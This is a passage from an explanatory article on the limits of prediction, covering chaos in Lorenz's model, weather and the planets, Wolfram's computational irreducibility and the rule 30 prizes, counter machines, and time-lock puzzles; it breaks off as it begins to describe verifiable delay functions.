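The number 28 represents the strength of the heating. At this value the fluid circulates one way for a while, then reverses, at intervals that look random. Lorenz noticed that the highest value Z reaches on one circuit almost determines the highest value on the next. He idealised that relation as a rule whose graph is two straight lines. Under this rule any error exactly doubles at every circuit, much as it does on average in the pond.

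Kehlet and Logg (2013), in *Quantifying the computability of the Lorenz system*, measured how far ahead a computer can accurately follow Lorenz's model. Errors grow on average by a factor of 10^(0.388t) over time t, a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.89, so each decimal digit of precision adds about 2.5 units of the model's time. The usual 16 digits last for about 40 units, and the researchers needed about 420 digits to reach 1,000. They had no exact solution to check against, so they repeated the computation with increasingly accurate methods until the answers agreed. Lorenz's computer carried about six digits, enough for roughly 25 units, though he computed solutions up to 60.

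Kehlet and Logg also show that a worst-case estimate can be far too pessimistic. If errors always grew at the fastest rate the equations allow, 16 digits would last only 1.1 time units. The long-run average rate is far lower because errors grow quickly in some places and shrink in others. Unlike the pond, Lorenz's model has no known formula that gives a later state directly, and according to *A posteriori error analysis of round-off errors in the numerical solution* (2015), the computation needed for an accurate solution rises rapidly with the time it covers.

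### Weather

Lorenz wrote that the prediction horizon for the real atmosphere might be a few days or a few centuries. He proposed testing whether one exists by looking for pairs of past days on which the weather was so alike that observers could not tell the two states apart. If the weather then developed differently, no forecasting method that relied on those observations could have been right both times.

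The familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Vonich and Hakim recount that errors in an early global model doubled every five days, and that Charney's group extrapolated the limit from that rate. In later simulations, the limit was about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts from slightly different starting states extends useful skill to about 23 days.

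These estimates depend on how the smallest errors behave. In Lorenz's 1963 model, all small errors grow at the same average rate, so better measurements could in principle extend the forecast to any length. In 1969 he proposed that the atmosphere is less predictable than this, because small eddies change faster than large ones and pass their errors up to them. If, for illustration, the last doubling of an error takes five days, the one before it two and a half, the one before that one and a quarter, and so on, the times never add up to more than ten days, however small the first error was. Some meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect, and it would limit how far ahead anyone could forecast, however precise the measurements.

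Machine-learned weather models have reopened the question of whether the weather can be predicted more than about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim obtained useful month-long forecasts from GraphCast by using the weather that followed to adjust the starting states. They suggest that errors in the small eddies may affect the large-scale weather only weakly, which would put the limit beyond two weeks. Their argument has some force because they compared the forecasts with real weather, not just with another run of the same model. But when they started GraphCast twice from almost identical states, the difference first shrank and then doubled about once a day, without the burst of early growth that the two-week limit depends on. This weakens their argument, because GraphCast, though chaotic, may be less so than the atmosphere.

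Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network on only the large-scale variables of a simplified atmosphere, and it learned a system whose Lyapunov exponent was about eight times smaller than the true one. They also trained networks on real weather records to predict the past, and one remained skilful for 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days forward. Running the physical equations backwards makes small errors grow explosively, so the network had learned something smoother than the real atmosphere.

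### The planets

Even the Solar System is chaotic, but its prediction horizon is very long. In 1989 the French astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that small errors in the positions of the inner planets grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, every five million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position would take a little over 100 million years to grow ten-billion-fold to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The same growth takes 33 weeks in the pond.

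| System | How small errors grow | What a ten times smaller starting error buys |
|---|---|---|
| Fish pond | Double every week | 3.3 weeks |
| Lorenz's 1963 model | Grow tenfold every 2.5 units of time | 2.5 units |
| Weather in GraphCast | Double every day | 3.3 days |
| Inner planets | Grow by a factor of 2.7 every five million years | About 11.5 million years |

So whether a user can forecast a chaotic system for as long as they need depends on λ, the starting error and the error they will accept.

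### Long-run averages

Past the horizon, a forecaster can often still predict how frequently each kind of state will occur. In the pond, repeated doubling spreads the angle evenly over the half-turn for almost every starting density, so the density is below any level s in a share (2/π) × arcsin(√s) of weeks. It will be below 0.001 in about 2% of weeks, though nobody can say far ahead which ones. A pond that starts at exactly 0.75 stays there, but a starting density picked at random has zero probability of being this or any other exception.

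Proving the same for Lorenz's model took almost 40 years. Mathematicians first studied *geometric Lorenz models*, idealised systems built to have the features seen in Lorenz's computer runs, and proved that in each one a single statistical distribution describes the long-run behaviour from almost any starting state. In 2002 Warwick Tucker proved that Lorenz's actual equations behave this way. Graça, Rojas and Zhong (2017), in *Computing geometric Lorenz attractors with arbitrary precision*, then showed that an algorithm can compute the distribution to any desired accuracy for any geometric Lorenz model whose defining data are computable. The statistics are therefore computable, although following any one trajectory for long is impractical.

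Weather and climate differ in the same way, since climate is the statistics of many weather states. A forecaster may be able to estimate how many rainy days a town will have in 2050 without being able to say whether it will rain there on a given day that year. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that machine-learned climate models, trained on simplified output from detailed simulations, can closely reproduce key statistics of those simulations.

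Those statistics hold only for one set of conditions. In Lorenz's model, lowering the heating number from 28 to below 1 makes the fluid come to rest. When conditions change, as they do when people add greenhouse gases to the air, the old averages no longer apply, and the new ones can be predicted only with a good enough rule. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point to simple data-driven models with missing variables that fail to predict them.

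### Nearby true trajectories

A computer run of a chaotic system can give trustworthy statistics long after it has left the trajectory it was meant to follow. One reason is *shadowing*. In many chaotic systems, a computed run with rounding errors stays close to some true trajectory that starts from a slightly different state.

In the pond example, suppose a computer stores the angle as a fraction of a half-turn, doubles it each week, and makes a small rounding error each time. One true trajectory stays close to the computed run forever. It starts from the computer's starting fraction plus half of the first error, a quarter of the second, an eighth of the third, and so on. By any later week, doubling has magnified these corrections so that they exactly account for all the rounding errors made so far. The remaining difference is half of the next error, plus a quarter of the one after it, and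 so on, which never adds up to more than the largest single rounding error.

But the corrected starting state depends on rounding errors the computer has not made yet, so nobody can know it in advance. Kehlet and Logg make a similar point about Lorenz's model, where earlier researchers used shadowing to justify much longer solutions, but for unknown starting states. Shadowing shows that a run is a realistic example of what the system can do, but it does not extend the forecast from a particular start.

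Vonich and Hakim's tuned starting states play a similar role for GraphCast. The researchers also ran into the limit on digits. Longer forecasts need ever finer adjustments to the starting state, so with 32-bit numbers, tuning for forecasts longer than 14 days gave little further improvement. They used 64-bit numbers to reach 32 days.

A shadowing trajectory may also be unusual. If a computer stores the pond's fraction to 53 binary places and doubles it exactly each week, every digit has moved past the point after 53 weeks, and the fraction is zero. The computer has made no rounding error, yet its pond stays empty from then on, whereas for almost every starting density the pond would never become empty. Lorenz described a related problem in 1963. A bounded run on a computer with finite memory must eventually repeat itself, even if the exact solution never does. He thought this harmless in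 practice as long as the number of possible states far exceeds the number of steps anyone will run.

### A boundary that holds for all time

Some facts about a chaotic system can be predicted indefinitely far ahead, without averaging. For example, Lorenz proved that every trajectory of his model eventually enters a bounded region and never leaves it.

1. Take the point where X = 0, Y = 0 and Z = 38, and let Q be half the squared distance from it to the current state. That is, Q = ½[X² + Y² + (Z − 38)²].
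2. The rate of change of Q is X times the rate of X, plus Y times the rate of Y, plus (Z − 38) times the rate of Z. Put Lorenz's three equations into this. All the terms containing XY or XYZ cancel, which leaves −10X² − Y² − (8/3)Z² + (304/3)Z.
3. Completing the square turns this into about 963 − 10X² − Y² − (8/3)(Z − 19)². Q can therefore grow only where the three squared terms add up to less than 963, which is the inside of an egg-shaped region.
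4. Every point of that region lies less than 40 from the chosen point. So outside a ball of radius 40 around the chosen point, Q always falls, and it falls at no less than some fixed rate. A trajectory that starts outside the ball must reach it in a finite time.
5. On the surface of the ball Q is falling, so no trajectory inside can cross to the outside.

Once a trajectory is in the ball, X and Y stay between −40 and 40 and Z stays between −2 and 78 forever. Being in the ball is an invariant, and the proof uses only algebra. The proof doesn't depend on λ, so it would still hold if errors grew a thousand times faster. It also covers every starting state, including those nobody has tried. But it can't be used to predict where in the ball the system will be at time 100, or even which way the fluid will be circulating.

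The proof applies to the equations, but a computer only approximates them in discrete time steps. Lorenz therefore also showed that a computed run that starts in a suitable region stays there if the steps are small enough. This was necessary because, as he showed for systems that conserve energy, the simplest stepping method eventually sends the solution to infinity, however small the steps, unless the solution is settling towards a steady state.

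Bounds like this are often loose. The states that Lorenz's model visits in the long run occupy no volume. Any small block of starting states stretches in one direction and flattens in others, shrinking to about 0.00007 of its volume in one circuit. The ball is enough to show that X will never exceed 41, but ruling out 30 requires finding a tighter region and proving that it also traps the trajectories.

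### Rare events and unknown statistics

Averages do not exclude rare events. Suppose that the fish die out if their density ever falls below one in a million. According to the formula for the pond, the density is that low in about 0.06% of weeks, or one week in 30 years. Ten years of records would probably contain no such week, and their average density would be close to one half, as expected. A keeper could calculate the danger from the rule but could not see it in those records.

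In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated the next five billion years of the Solar System 2,501 times, from starting states consistent with current measurements. In about 1% of the runs, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that it could collide with Venus or the Sun. They could estimate that chance because they trusted the equations. Machine-learned weather models, which learn their rules from past data, are weakest at forecasting unprecedented extremes. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite several studies in which such forecasts failed, although the models can sometimes learn from similar events in other parts of the world.

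Forecasters must also know a system's statistics before they can rely on them, and Braverman, Grigo and Rojas proved that for some noise-free systems no algorithm can compute them. Even where the averages are computable, a long record can be misleading. In Lorenz's first run, the fluid settled after about 85 steps into regular swings around one steady circulation, each slightly larger than the last. An observer who had watched 1,600 steps would have had good reason to think that the fluid would never reverse, but irregular reversals began near step 1,650.

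## What is computational irreducibility, and has any system been proved to have it?

Wolfram conjectures that most systems, unlike the fish pond, are what he calls *computationally irreducible*, meaning that no general method finds their state after n steps substantially faster than by running the n steps.

The word "substantially" matters because some savings are nearly always possible. Zwirn and Delahaye cite a theorem that anyone can make a Turing machine run ten or a thousand times faster, apart from the time it takes to read its input, by packing several symbols into one. A constant-factor speedup like this therefore doesn't count as a shortcut.

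### Elementary cellular automata

Wolfram's main examples are *elementary cellular automata*. Each starts with an endless row of black or white cells. A rule produces the next row, and each cell's new colour depends only on the previous colours of that cell and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Each rule is named after the binary number formed by its eight results, with black as 1 and white as 0.

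| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In 1981 Wolfram ran all of these rules on a computer, expecting simple rules to behave simply. Most did, but rule 30, started from a single black cell, produced a triangle with regular stripes on its left side and a pattern on its right that looks random.

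### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram published the idea of irreducibility in a physics journal in 1985 and made it central to his 2002 book, *A New Kind of Science*. There he derived it from a broader conjecture, the *Principle of Computational Equivalence*, which is that almost all processes that are not obviously simple "can be viewed as computations of equivalent sophistication".

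Wolfram explains in *Can AI Solve Science?* that a system computes its own behaviour, and anyone who wants to predict it must compute too. If the two computations are "at most equivalent in their sophistication", the predictor can't systematically jump ahead.

This argument has a gap. In the usual sense, two systems are equivalent if each can carry out any computation that the other can, but one may still be far faster. Wolfram's best example of a sophisticated simple system is rule 110, which Matthew Cook proved universal. Three other elementary rules are rule 110 with left and right, black and white, or both pairs exchanged, and nobody has proved any of the remaining 252 universal. Wolfram also points out that proving a rule universal doesn't show how it behaves from a particular starting row. Rule 110 can imitate any Turing machine from a suitable start, but a row of all white cells stays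 white.

Very simple rules seem to be enough for universality. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, 2026) reproduces rule 110 by alternating three simpler rules along the row, none of which distinguishes left from right. More than 90% of random starts settle into rule 110's behaviour. This fits Wolfram's view that sophisticated computation is common, but it doesn't show how quickly anyone could predict the outcome.

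### Rule 90 has a shortcut

Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours in the row above is black. If black is 1 and white is 0, the cell's new value is the remainder when the sum of those two neighbours is divided by 2.

After two steps of the rule, each cell is the sum of the starting values of the cell two places to its left, the cell itself counted twice, and the cell two places to its right. The value counted twice leaves no remainder when divided by 2, so it drops out, and each cell is the sum of the cells two places away on either side. The same cancellation happens when the two-step rule is repeated, so after four steps each cell is the sum of the cells four places away on either side. This continues for 8, 16 and every later power of 2.

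Suppose you want row 1,040, starting from one black cell at position 0. Since 1,040 = 16 + 1,024, two jumps are enough:

1. After 16 steps, there are black cells at positions −16 and 16 only.
2. After another 1,024 steps, each of those has been replaced by two black cells, 1,024 places to its left and right. Row 1,040 therefore has black cells at −1,040, −1,008, 1,008 and 1,040, and every other cell is white.

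Running the rule row by row would take about 1.08 million cell updates.

### Rule 30 and its prizes

No one knows a similar trick for rule 30. If p, q and r are the left, middle and right cells above, rule 30 gives the remainder of p + q + r + qr after division by 2. Without the product qr, this would be rule 150, for which the same kind of cancellation works. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, observes that all the complexity of rule 30 comes from this one term. As far as he can tell, the expressions for many steps of the rule keep growing as the number of steps increases.

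In that post Wolfram offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about the centre column of the triangle, which begins 1101110011:

1. Does the column never settle into a repeating cycle?
2. Do black and white cells occur equally often in the long run?
3. Does the computation needed to find the nth cell grow at least in proportion to n?

According to a self-published project page, Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, all three questions were still open in October 2026.

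Researchers have made the most progress on question 1. The column doesn't repeat in its first billion cells, and Erica Jen proved in 1986 that at most one column can eventually repeat. For neighbouring columns, her proof uses the fact that a cell, the cell to its right and the cell below it determine the cell to its left, so two neighbouring columns determine every column to their left. If both columns repeated from some row onwards, every column to their left would repeat from that row too, with the same period. But a column far enough to the left stays white for more than one period after that row, so it would have to stay white forever. This is impossible because the triangle's black edge eventually reaches it.

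The sideways argument needs two columns, so it can't settle the question for the centre column alone. Condrey (2026) proves in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that no column can become permanently black or permanently white if the starting row has a finite, non-zero number of black cells. Whether a column can end up repeating every two rows is still open. Rule 90 can also be run sideways, but its centre column stays white forever if it starts with one black cell on each side of the centre. This makes a proof for rule 30 difficult, because it has to use a property that rule 90 lacks.

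On question 2, 500,025,038 of the first billion cells are black. That is 25,038 more than half, while the number of heads in a billion fair coin tosses would typically differ from half by about 15,800, so the count is consistent with equal frequencies. Wolfram notes that if every starting row is equally likely, it is easy to prove that black and white are equally common. Changing the left cell always changes the result, so if the left neighbour is black half the time, the result is too. But the prize question is about one particular starting row, which the proof doesn't cover.

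Question 3 comes closest to asking whether rule 30 is irreducible. Running the rule to row n takes about n² cell updates, so even a "yes" would leave room for a method that needs far fewer. Wolfram accepts that known regularities in the pattern could reduce the work below n². He has looked for bigger savings with statistical tests and neural networks and found none.

Rule 150 has a very simple shortcut for the column next to the centre. The column depends only on whether the binary form of the row number ends in an even or odd number of zeros, so a machine with four internal states can work it out by reading the digits from the right. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that any machine of this type would need at least 8,191 states to work out rule 30's centre column. The result doesn't exclude other kinds of shortcut.

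A single program that finds the nth cell quickly could settle question 3 with a "no", but a "yes" requires a proof about every possible program. Wolfram expects a "yes", but he writes that mathematicians have proved only very weak limits of this kind, such as the fact that a program needs enough time to read the digits of n.

### Making the idea precise

Zwirn and Delahaye compared the time it takes to run an elementary rule from one black cell to row n with the time it takes to find row n directly. The table shows how the number of steps grows with n, ignoring constant factors.

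| Rules | Pattern from one black cell | Running the rule to row n | Finding row n directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 8, 32 | Vanishes | n | Constant |
| 4, 12, 36 | One cell that never changes | n | Constant |
| 2, 6, 16, 24 | A thin sloping line | n | n |
| 90, 158 | A widening regular pattern | n² | n |
| 30, 110 | A widening irregular pattern | n² | Unknown |

The sloping line is completely predictable even though no method is faster than running its rule, so irreducibility can't just mean that no faster method exists. Wolfram's idea also includes the claim that the only way to reach state n is through the states before it. Taken literally, this is too strict, because a program could run rule 30 with black and white exchanged and swap them back at the end. It would never write down any of the earlier rows, but it wouldn't be a shortcut.

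Zwirn and Delahaye tried several measures before settling on a definition. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A system might count as irreducible if the complexity of its nth state were always at least about that of the number n. But a rule that adds a black cell to each end of a black bar meets this condition, even though its nth row is easy to predict. Kolmogorov complexity can't separate easy rules from hard ones, because "run this rule for n steps" is a short description of the nth row under any rule. It also fails for systems whose states are just "yes" or "no", because the complexity of a single answer cannot grow.

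Charles Bennett's *logical depth* is the time the shortest program takes to print a string. It doesn't capture irreducibility either, though it seems more promising because a state could have a short description that takes a very long time to carry out. A "yes" or "no" can never be deep, since a program can print it at once. Depth also allows a different shortest program for every state, while irreducibility concerns one general program that has to work for every n.

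Under their final definition, a rule is irreducible if every program that can compute row n for every n must produce, in order, an intermediate item of data for each earlier row. A single fixed helper program must be able to recover each row from its item, using an amount of computation that becomes negligible compared with the average needed for one step of the fastest step-by-step simulation.

From this they prove that nobody can predict an irreducible rule faster than by simulating it, apart from a constant factor:

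1. Take any program that computes row n for every n. By the definition, it passes through data from which the helper can recover each earlier row.
2. Change the program so that it pauses at each item, runs the helper, writes down the row and carries on.
3. The new program writes out every row in order, so it is a step-by-step simulation. The helper's work adds a negligible amount to its running time.
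4. The new program can't be faster than the fastest simulation, so the original program can't be either.

The definition has a problem that isn't apparent from their theorem. A step of rule 30 takes about as many operations as the row has cells, and the helper must recover a row in far fewer, which is too few even to swap the colours. The colour-swapping program would then seem to disqualify rule 30, although the definition was meant to allow for programs like it. The problem doesn't arise for a single cell in each row, such as the centre cell, and Zwirn and Delahaye extend their definition to any function from whole numbers to whole numbers.

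The paper leaves open whether any particular system meets the definition. A proof would have to cover every program that computes the right answers, including programs nobody has thought of. Its suggested candidates include rules 30 and 110, the nth prime number, and 2ⁿ written in decimal.

The last of these, 2ⁿ, is not irreducible by Zwirn and Delahaye's own theorem, because for large n it can be computed much faster than by listing the powers of 2 up to it. Writing out that list takes about 0.15n² digits. Repeated squaring reaches 2ⁿ in a few multiplications for each binary digit of n, and with fast methods known since 1971, the time for each multiplication grows only slightly faster than n. Wolfram describes the same method for powers of 3, whose digits also form a complex-looking pattern.

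### Computations that provably resist speed-up

The *time hierarchy theorem* shows that some computations can't be sped up much. Its proof adds a time limit to Turing's argument about halting. It uses a time-limited program that reads the text of another program P, of length n, and runs P on that text for up to n² steps. If P answers "yes" or "no" in that time, the time-limited program gives the opposite answer, and otherwise it answers "no". Any program that always finishes well within n² steps disagrees with the time-limited program on at least one text, namely its own, so it can't compute the same function. The time-limited program needs only slightly more than n² steps. Zwirn and Delahaye state one consequence, that some functions can be computed in about n² × (log n)² steps but not in n².

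The theorem also implies that a universal machine can be sped up by at most a factor of about (log n)² across all its inputs. A good universal machine runs any other program with a slowdown of only about log n, so a much larger speedup would make every program run faster, including those that the theorem shows can't.

This proves that some computations have no large shortcuts, and that any universal machine with a small slowdown can carry them out. But the proof uses examples designed to defeat their predictors, much as Contrary was designed to defeat Checker. The theorem doesn't establish whether a simple system started from a simple state has a shortcut.

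In Cook's construction, rule 110 imitates a Turing machine with an exponential slowdown, so a computation that takes the Turing machine a thousand steps could take rule 110 an astronomical number. In *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (2006), Turlough Neary and Damien Woods reduced the slowdown to a polynomial.

This allowed them to prove that predicting t steps of rule 110 is *P-complete*. *P* is the class of yes-or-no questions that one processor can answer in polynomial time. *NC* is the class that a polynomial number of processors can answer in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the question's length. If someone found a parallel method this fast for a P-complete question, there would be one for every question in P, and the two classes would be equal. Most researchers believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it. Even if they do, the proof rules out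 only very large parallel speed-ups. A method that cut t rounds of parallel work to the square root of t would still be possible.

Their construction also rules out one kind of shortcut for rule 110, whether or not P equals NC. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems that can be solved in exponential time can't be solved in polynomial time by any method. Rule 110 can run the computations that solve them with only a polynomial slowdown. So no formula can find a cell in row t, for every starting row with a finite description, in time polynomial in the length of that description and the number of digits in t. Rule 90 does have a formula that fast. Because the result covers all these starting rows together, rule 110 might still have a shortcut for a particular one, such as a single black cell. The result doesn't apply to rule 30, because nobody has proved that rule 30 is universal.

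### Degrees of difficulty

The Principle of Computational Equivalence is still a conjecture, and Wolfram supports it with examples. In 2007 he offered a prize for deciding whether a particular Turing machine with two states and three colours was universal. The answer came within months, and it was yes. He counts this as strong evidence for the principle.

Scott Aaronson's 2002 review of *A New Kind of Science* used standard techniques from theoretical computer science to address some of the book's questions about computation. Those techniques suggest an objection to the book's Principle of Computational Equivalence, which divides processes into those that are obviously simple and those that are equivalent to one another in computational power. Complexity theory distinguishes many degrees of difficulty among processes that aren't simple. On an input of size n, some take n² steps and others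 2ⁿ, and some divide easily among many processors while others apparently don't. For someone trying to make a forecast in time, these differences matter more than whether the systems could in principle imitate each other.

The principle is also hard to test because "obviously simple" has no exact meaning. If someone found a shortcut for rule 30, a defender could say the rule had been simple all along.

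### Predicting a coarser picture

Another objection is that a forecaster may not need the exact state. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested this on all 256 elementary rules in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004). They used *coarse-graining*, which describes a system by blocks or averages to drop detail and keep large-scale behaviour.

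They divided the row into blocks of N cells, replaced each block with a single new cell according to a fixed dictionary, and looked only at every Nth row. Then they searched for dictionaries that made the coarser pattern follow a cellular automaton rule of its own. For rule 90, one such dictionary replaces each pair of cells with its left cell. Two steps of rule 90 set each cell to the sum, modulo 2, of the cells two places away on either side. For a kept cell, those are its nearest kept neighbours, so the coarse pattern also follows rule 90.

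Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules, including rule 110. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror-image and colour-swapped versions. They searched only small blocks, so these 16 rules may still have coarse descriptions.

The number 240 makes the result sound stronger than it is, because some coarse descriptions contain almost no information. For example, rule 110 can never produce the block 01010, so this block can appear only in the starting row. If the dictionary marks each block of five cells as 1 when it is 01010 and 0 otherwise, every coarse cell is 0 from the second coarse row onwards. This description is perfectly predictable, but it is no use for forecasting.

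### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram writes that wherever there is irreducibility there are also "an infinite number of pockets of computational reducibility", meaning aspects of the system that someone can predict with limited effort. In his view, science succeeds because scientists concentrate on these pockets.

This reply reconciles his claim with the success of physics, but it also weakens the claim's implications. If every irreducible system has infinitely many predictable aspects, we can't infer from a system's irreducibility that a particular question about it is hard. Anyone who says that some property can't be foreseen has to show that it isn't one of the predictable aspects.

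Rule 30 has infinitely many pockets of this kind along the right edge of its triangle. On each diagonal parallel to that edge, the next cell depends only on the current cell and the two neighbouring diagonals closer to the edge. Once those two have completed a common cycle, the diagonal has either returned to its starting colour or switched to the other one, in which case a second cycle switches it back. So every diagonal repeats with a period that is a power of 2. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) proves an upper limit on the period at each depth.

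According to *Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler*, the 54th diagonal of Rule 30 repeats every 4,194,304 rows. Its cell in row one trillion is therefore the same as its cell in row 2,428,928, so predicting it can skip more than 99.999% of the steps. Rowland's *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2006) used regularities like these to compute, as far as row 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion), the outermost 121 diagonals that are not entirely white.

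This doesn't help with the prize questions, because the centre column reaches a deeper diagonal with each new row. The centre cell of row n lies about n diagonals in from the edge, and the period of the 54th diagonal is already far longer than the 54 rows the column takes to reach it.

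## Can a system have one of these limits without the others?

Yes. The fish pond is chaotic, but it has a formula for any later week that doesn't require calculating the weeks in between. Rule 30 has no known shortcut, even though anyone can write down its starting row exactly. The four examples in this table show other ways the limits can occur separately.

| Separation | Example | What is easy | What is hard |
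|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic, with a shortcut | The cat map, which stretches a picture and wraps it back into its frame | Jumping to step n from an exact start | Forecasting from a measured start |
| Undecidable, with no error to amplify | A counter machine that starts from exact whole numbers | Finding the exact state after any stated number of steps | Telling, for every start, whether the machine ever stops |
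| Decidable, but slow | A time-lock puzzle, which squares a number over and over | Getting the answer at once, for whoever designed the puzzle | Getting it early, for everyone else (believed, not proved) |
| Slow to compute, but quick to check | A verifiable delay function | Checking a result that someone else claims | Producing that result early (believed, not proved) |

### The cat map

The Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold illustrated this map in the 1960s with a picture of a cat. Each point of a square picture has coordinates x and y between 0 and 1. At each step the point (x, y) moves to (x + y, x + 2y), and a point that leaves the square at one edge re-enters at the opposite edge. Almost any small error soon grows by a factor of about 2.618 per step, so the Lyapunov exponent is about 0.96. An error of one millionth of the picture's width grows to the full width in about 14 steps.

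One step multiplies the coordinates by a 2×2 matrix M with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), so n steps multiply them by Mⁿ. Repeated squaring reaches high powers quickly:

- M² has rows (2, 3) and (3, 5).
- M⁴ has rows (13, 21) and (21, 34).
- M⁸ has rows (610, 987) and (987, 1597).

The entries are Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it. Finding M^1000 takes nine squarings and five other multiplications instead of a thousand steps. But its entries have 418 digits, so the position after 1,000 steps depends on the starting coordinates to about 418 decimal places. As with the pond, the shortcut saves computation but does not let us forecast further ahead from a measurement.

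On a finite grid, the starting point can be specified exactly. If the picture is N pixels wide and the coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to N − 1, the map shuffles the pixels, and after enough steps every pixel is back where it began. *Periods of the discretized Arnold's Cat Mapping and its extension to n-dimensions* (Nance, 2011) relates the number of steps to which Fibonacci numbers N divides. The number of steps varies irregularly with N. A picture 100 pixels wide returns after 150 steps, but one 101 pixels wide returns after only 25, because the entries of M²⁵ leave remainders of 1, 0, 0 and 1 when divided by 101. You can therefore find where pixel (1, 0) of the wider picture will be after 1,003 steps by dropping 40 full cycles and taking the remaining three steps, to (1, 1), (2, 3) and (5, 8).

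The map is no longer strictly chaotic on a grid, because two different pixels are always at least one pixel apart and every trajectory repeats. In a picture a million pixels wide, a forecast that starts one pixel off will still be useless after about 14 steps.

Being able to jump straight to step n does not always tell us whether something will ever happen. On a grid, we can find out by running one full cycle. But if a system multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed matrix at each step, without wrapping round, nobody knows whether an algorithm can always tell if the state will ever land on a given plane. This is the Skolem problem, which Bournez and Pouly describe as famously open.

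### A counter machine

A *counter machine* has a few counters, each holding a whole number with no upper limit, and a finite list of instructions. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or choose the next instruction based on whether the counter is at zero. Delvenne, Kürka and Blondel, in *Decidability and Universality in Symbolic Dynamical Systems*, cite Marvin Minsky's 1961 proof that for some counter machines no algorithm can tell, for every pair of states, whether the first ever leads to the second.

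Such a machine can imitate a Turing machine by storing the tape as two numbers. One counter holds the tape to the left of the head as a binary number, and another holds the tape to the right. To add a digit to one side, the machine doubles that side's number and adds the digit. To remove a digit, it halves the number, and the remainder is the digit. It doubles a number by repeatedly subtracting 1 from the counter that holds it and adding 2 to an empty counter, until the original counter reaches zero.

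Moore's generalized shifts store a tape in the digits of a position, so a tiny error in the position changes the tape. A counter machine that starts from the numbers 12 and 5 avoids this problem because its starting values are exact, with no measurement involved. In both systems, only questions with no time limit are undecidable.

Undecidability also doesn't mean that every step has to be worked through. The machine takes trillions of steps to double a counter that holds a trillion, but a forecaster can replace them all with one multiplication. The simulators that Busy Beaver researchers use on six-state machines save time in the same way.

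However, undecidability is not completely independent of sensitivity. Delvenne and colleagues study systems whose states are sequences of symbols and prove that an undecidable one must have at least one *sensitive* state. A state is sensitive if there are states arbitrarily close to it whose paths eventually separate from its own by at least a fixed distance. Without sensitive states, starting states that agreed to some fixed precision would stay close together forever, so an algorithm could sort all the starting states into finitely many groups and check each group.

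This can be applied to counter machines by letting a counter hold "infinity" and measuring distance so that very large numbers are all close together. Every state with finite counters is then at least some minimum distance from every other state, so only states with an infinite counter can be sensitive to small changes. A machine that starts with finite counters never reaches such a state.

### Time-lock puzzles

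A *time-lock puzzle* locks a message so that nobody can read it until they have done a long calculation. The cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the best-known version in 1996. The designer multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes only the product N. The solver squares a starting number, keeps the remainder after dividing by N, and repeats these steps on the remainder a stated number of times. The final remainder unlocks the message.

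For example, take p = 7 and q = 11, so that N = 77, and square ten times starting from 2. The remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. The designer can reach it without going through the others:

1. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 2^1024.
2. The designer multiplies p − 1 by q − 1 to get 60. By a theorem of Leonhard Euler, adding 60 to the power does not change the remainder.
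3. Dividing 1,024 by 60 leaves 4, so 2^1024 has the same remainder as 2⁴, which is 16.

With a number as small as 77, a solver could find the factors or notice the repeating pattern, so real puzzles use an N with hundreds of digits. In 1999 Rivest published one that needed almost 80 trillion squarings, which he expected to take about 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing on one processor core. The designer, who knows the factors, needs only about 2,100 squarings.

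The puzzle is decidable because the number of squarings is fixed, so it always produces an answer. It uses the same arithmetic as the pond, since each squaring doubles the exponent just as each week doubles the pond's angle. The number 60 serves the same purpose as the known denominator of the pond's angle, but the designer keeps it secret.

So a system's designer may have a shortcut that an outsider lacks. For any particular N, a fast program exists, because someone could write one with the secret number built in, but the outsider does not know which program it is. Failing to find a shortcut after a hard search therefore does not prove that there is none.

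Mathematicians believe that outsiders have no shortcut, but they have not proved it. Anyone who can factor N can use the designer's method, and nobody has proved that factoring large numbers has to be slow. A large enough quantum computer could factor N quickly using an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994. There may also be a faster way to do the squarings without factoring N. Lior Rotem and Gil Segev showed in 2020 that a big enough speed-up would provide a way to factor N, but their proof covers only methods limited to ordinary arithmetic on the remainders.

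### Verifiable delay functions

Anyone could check a claimed solution to such a calculation by doing all the squarings again. A *verifiable delay function* removes that need. It takes a long time to compute, even with many processors, and has only one correct output for each input, but whoever computes it can also produce a short proof that anyone can check quickly. Dan Boneh, Joseph Bonneau, Benedikt Bünz and Ben Fisch defined these functions in 2018, and Benjamin Wesolowski and Krzysztof Pietrzak each found a way to build one from repeated squaring.

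In Wesolowski's version, the check works like this:

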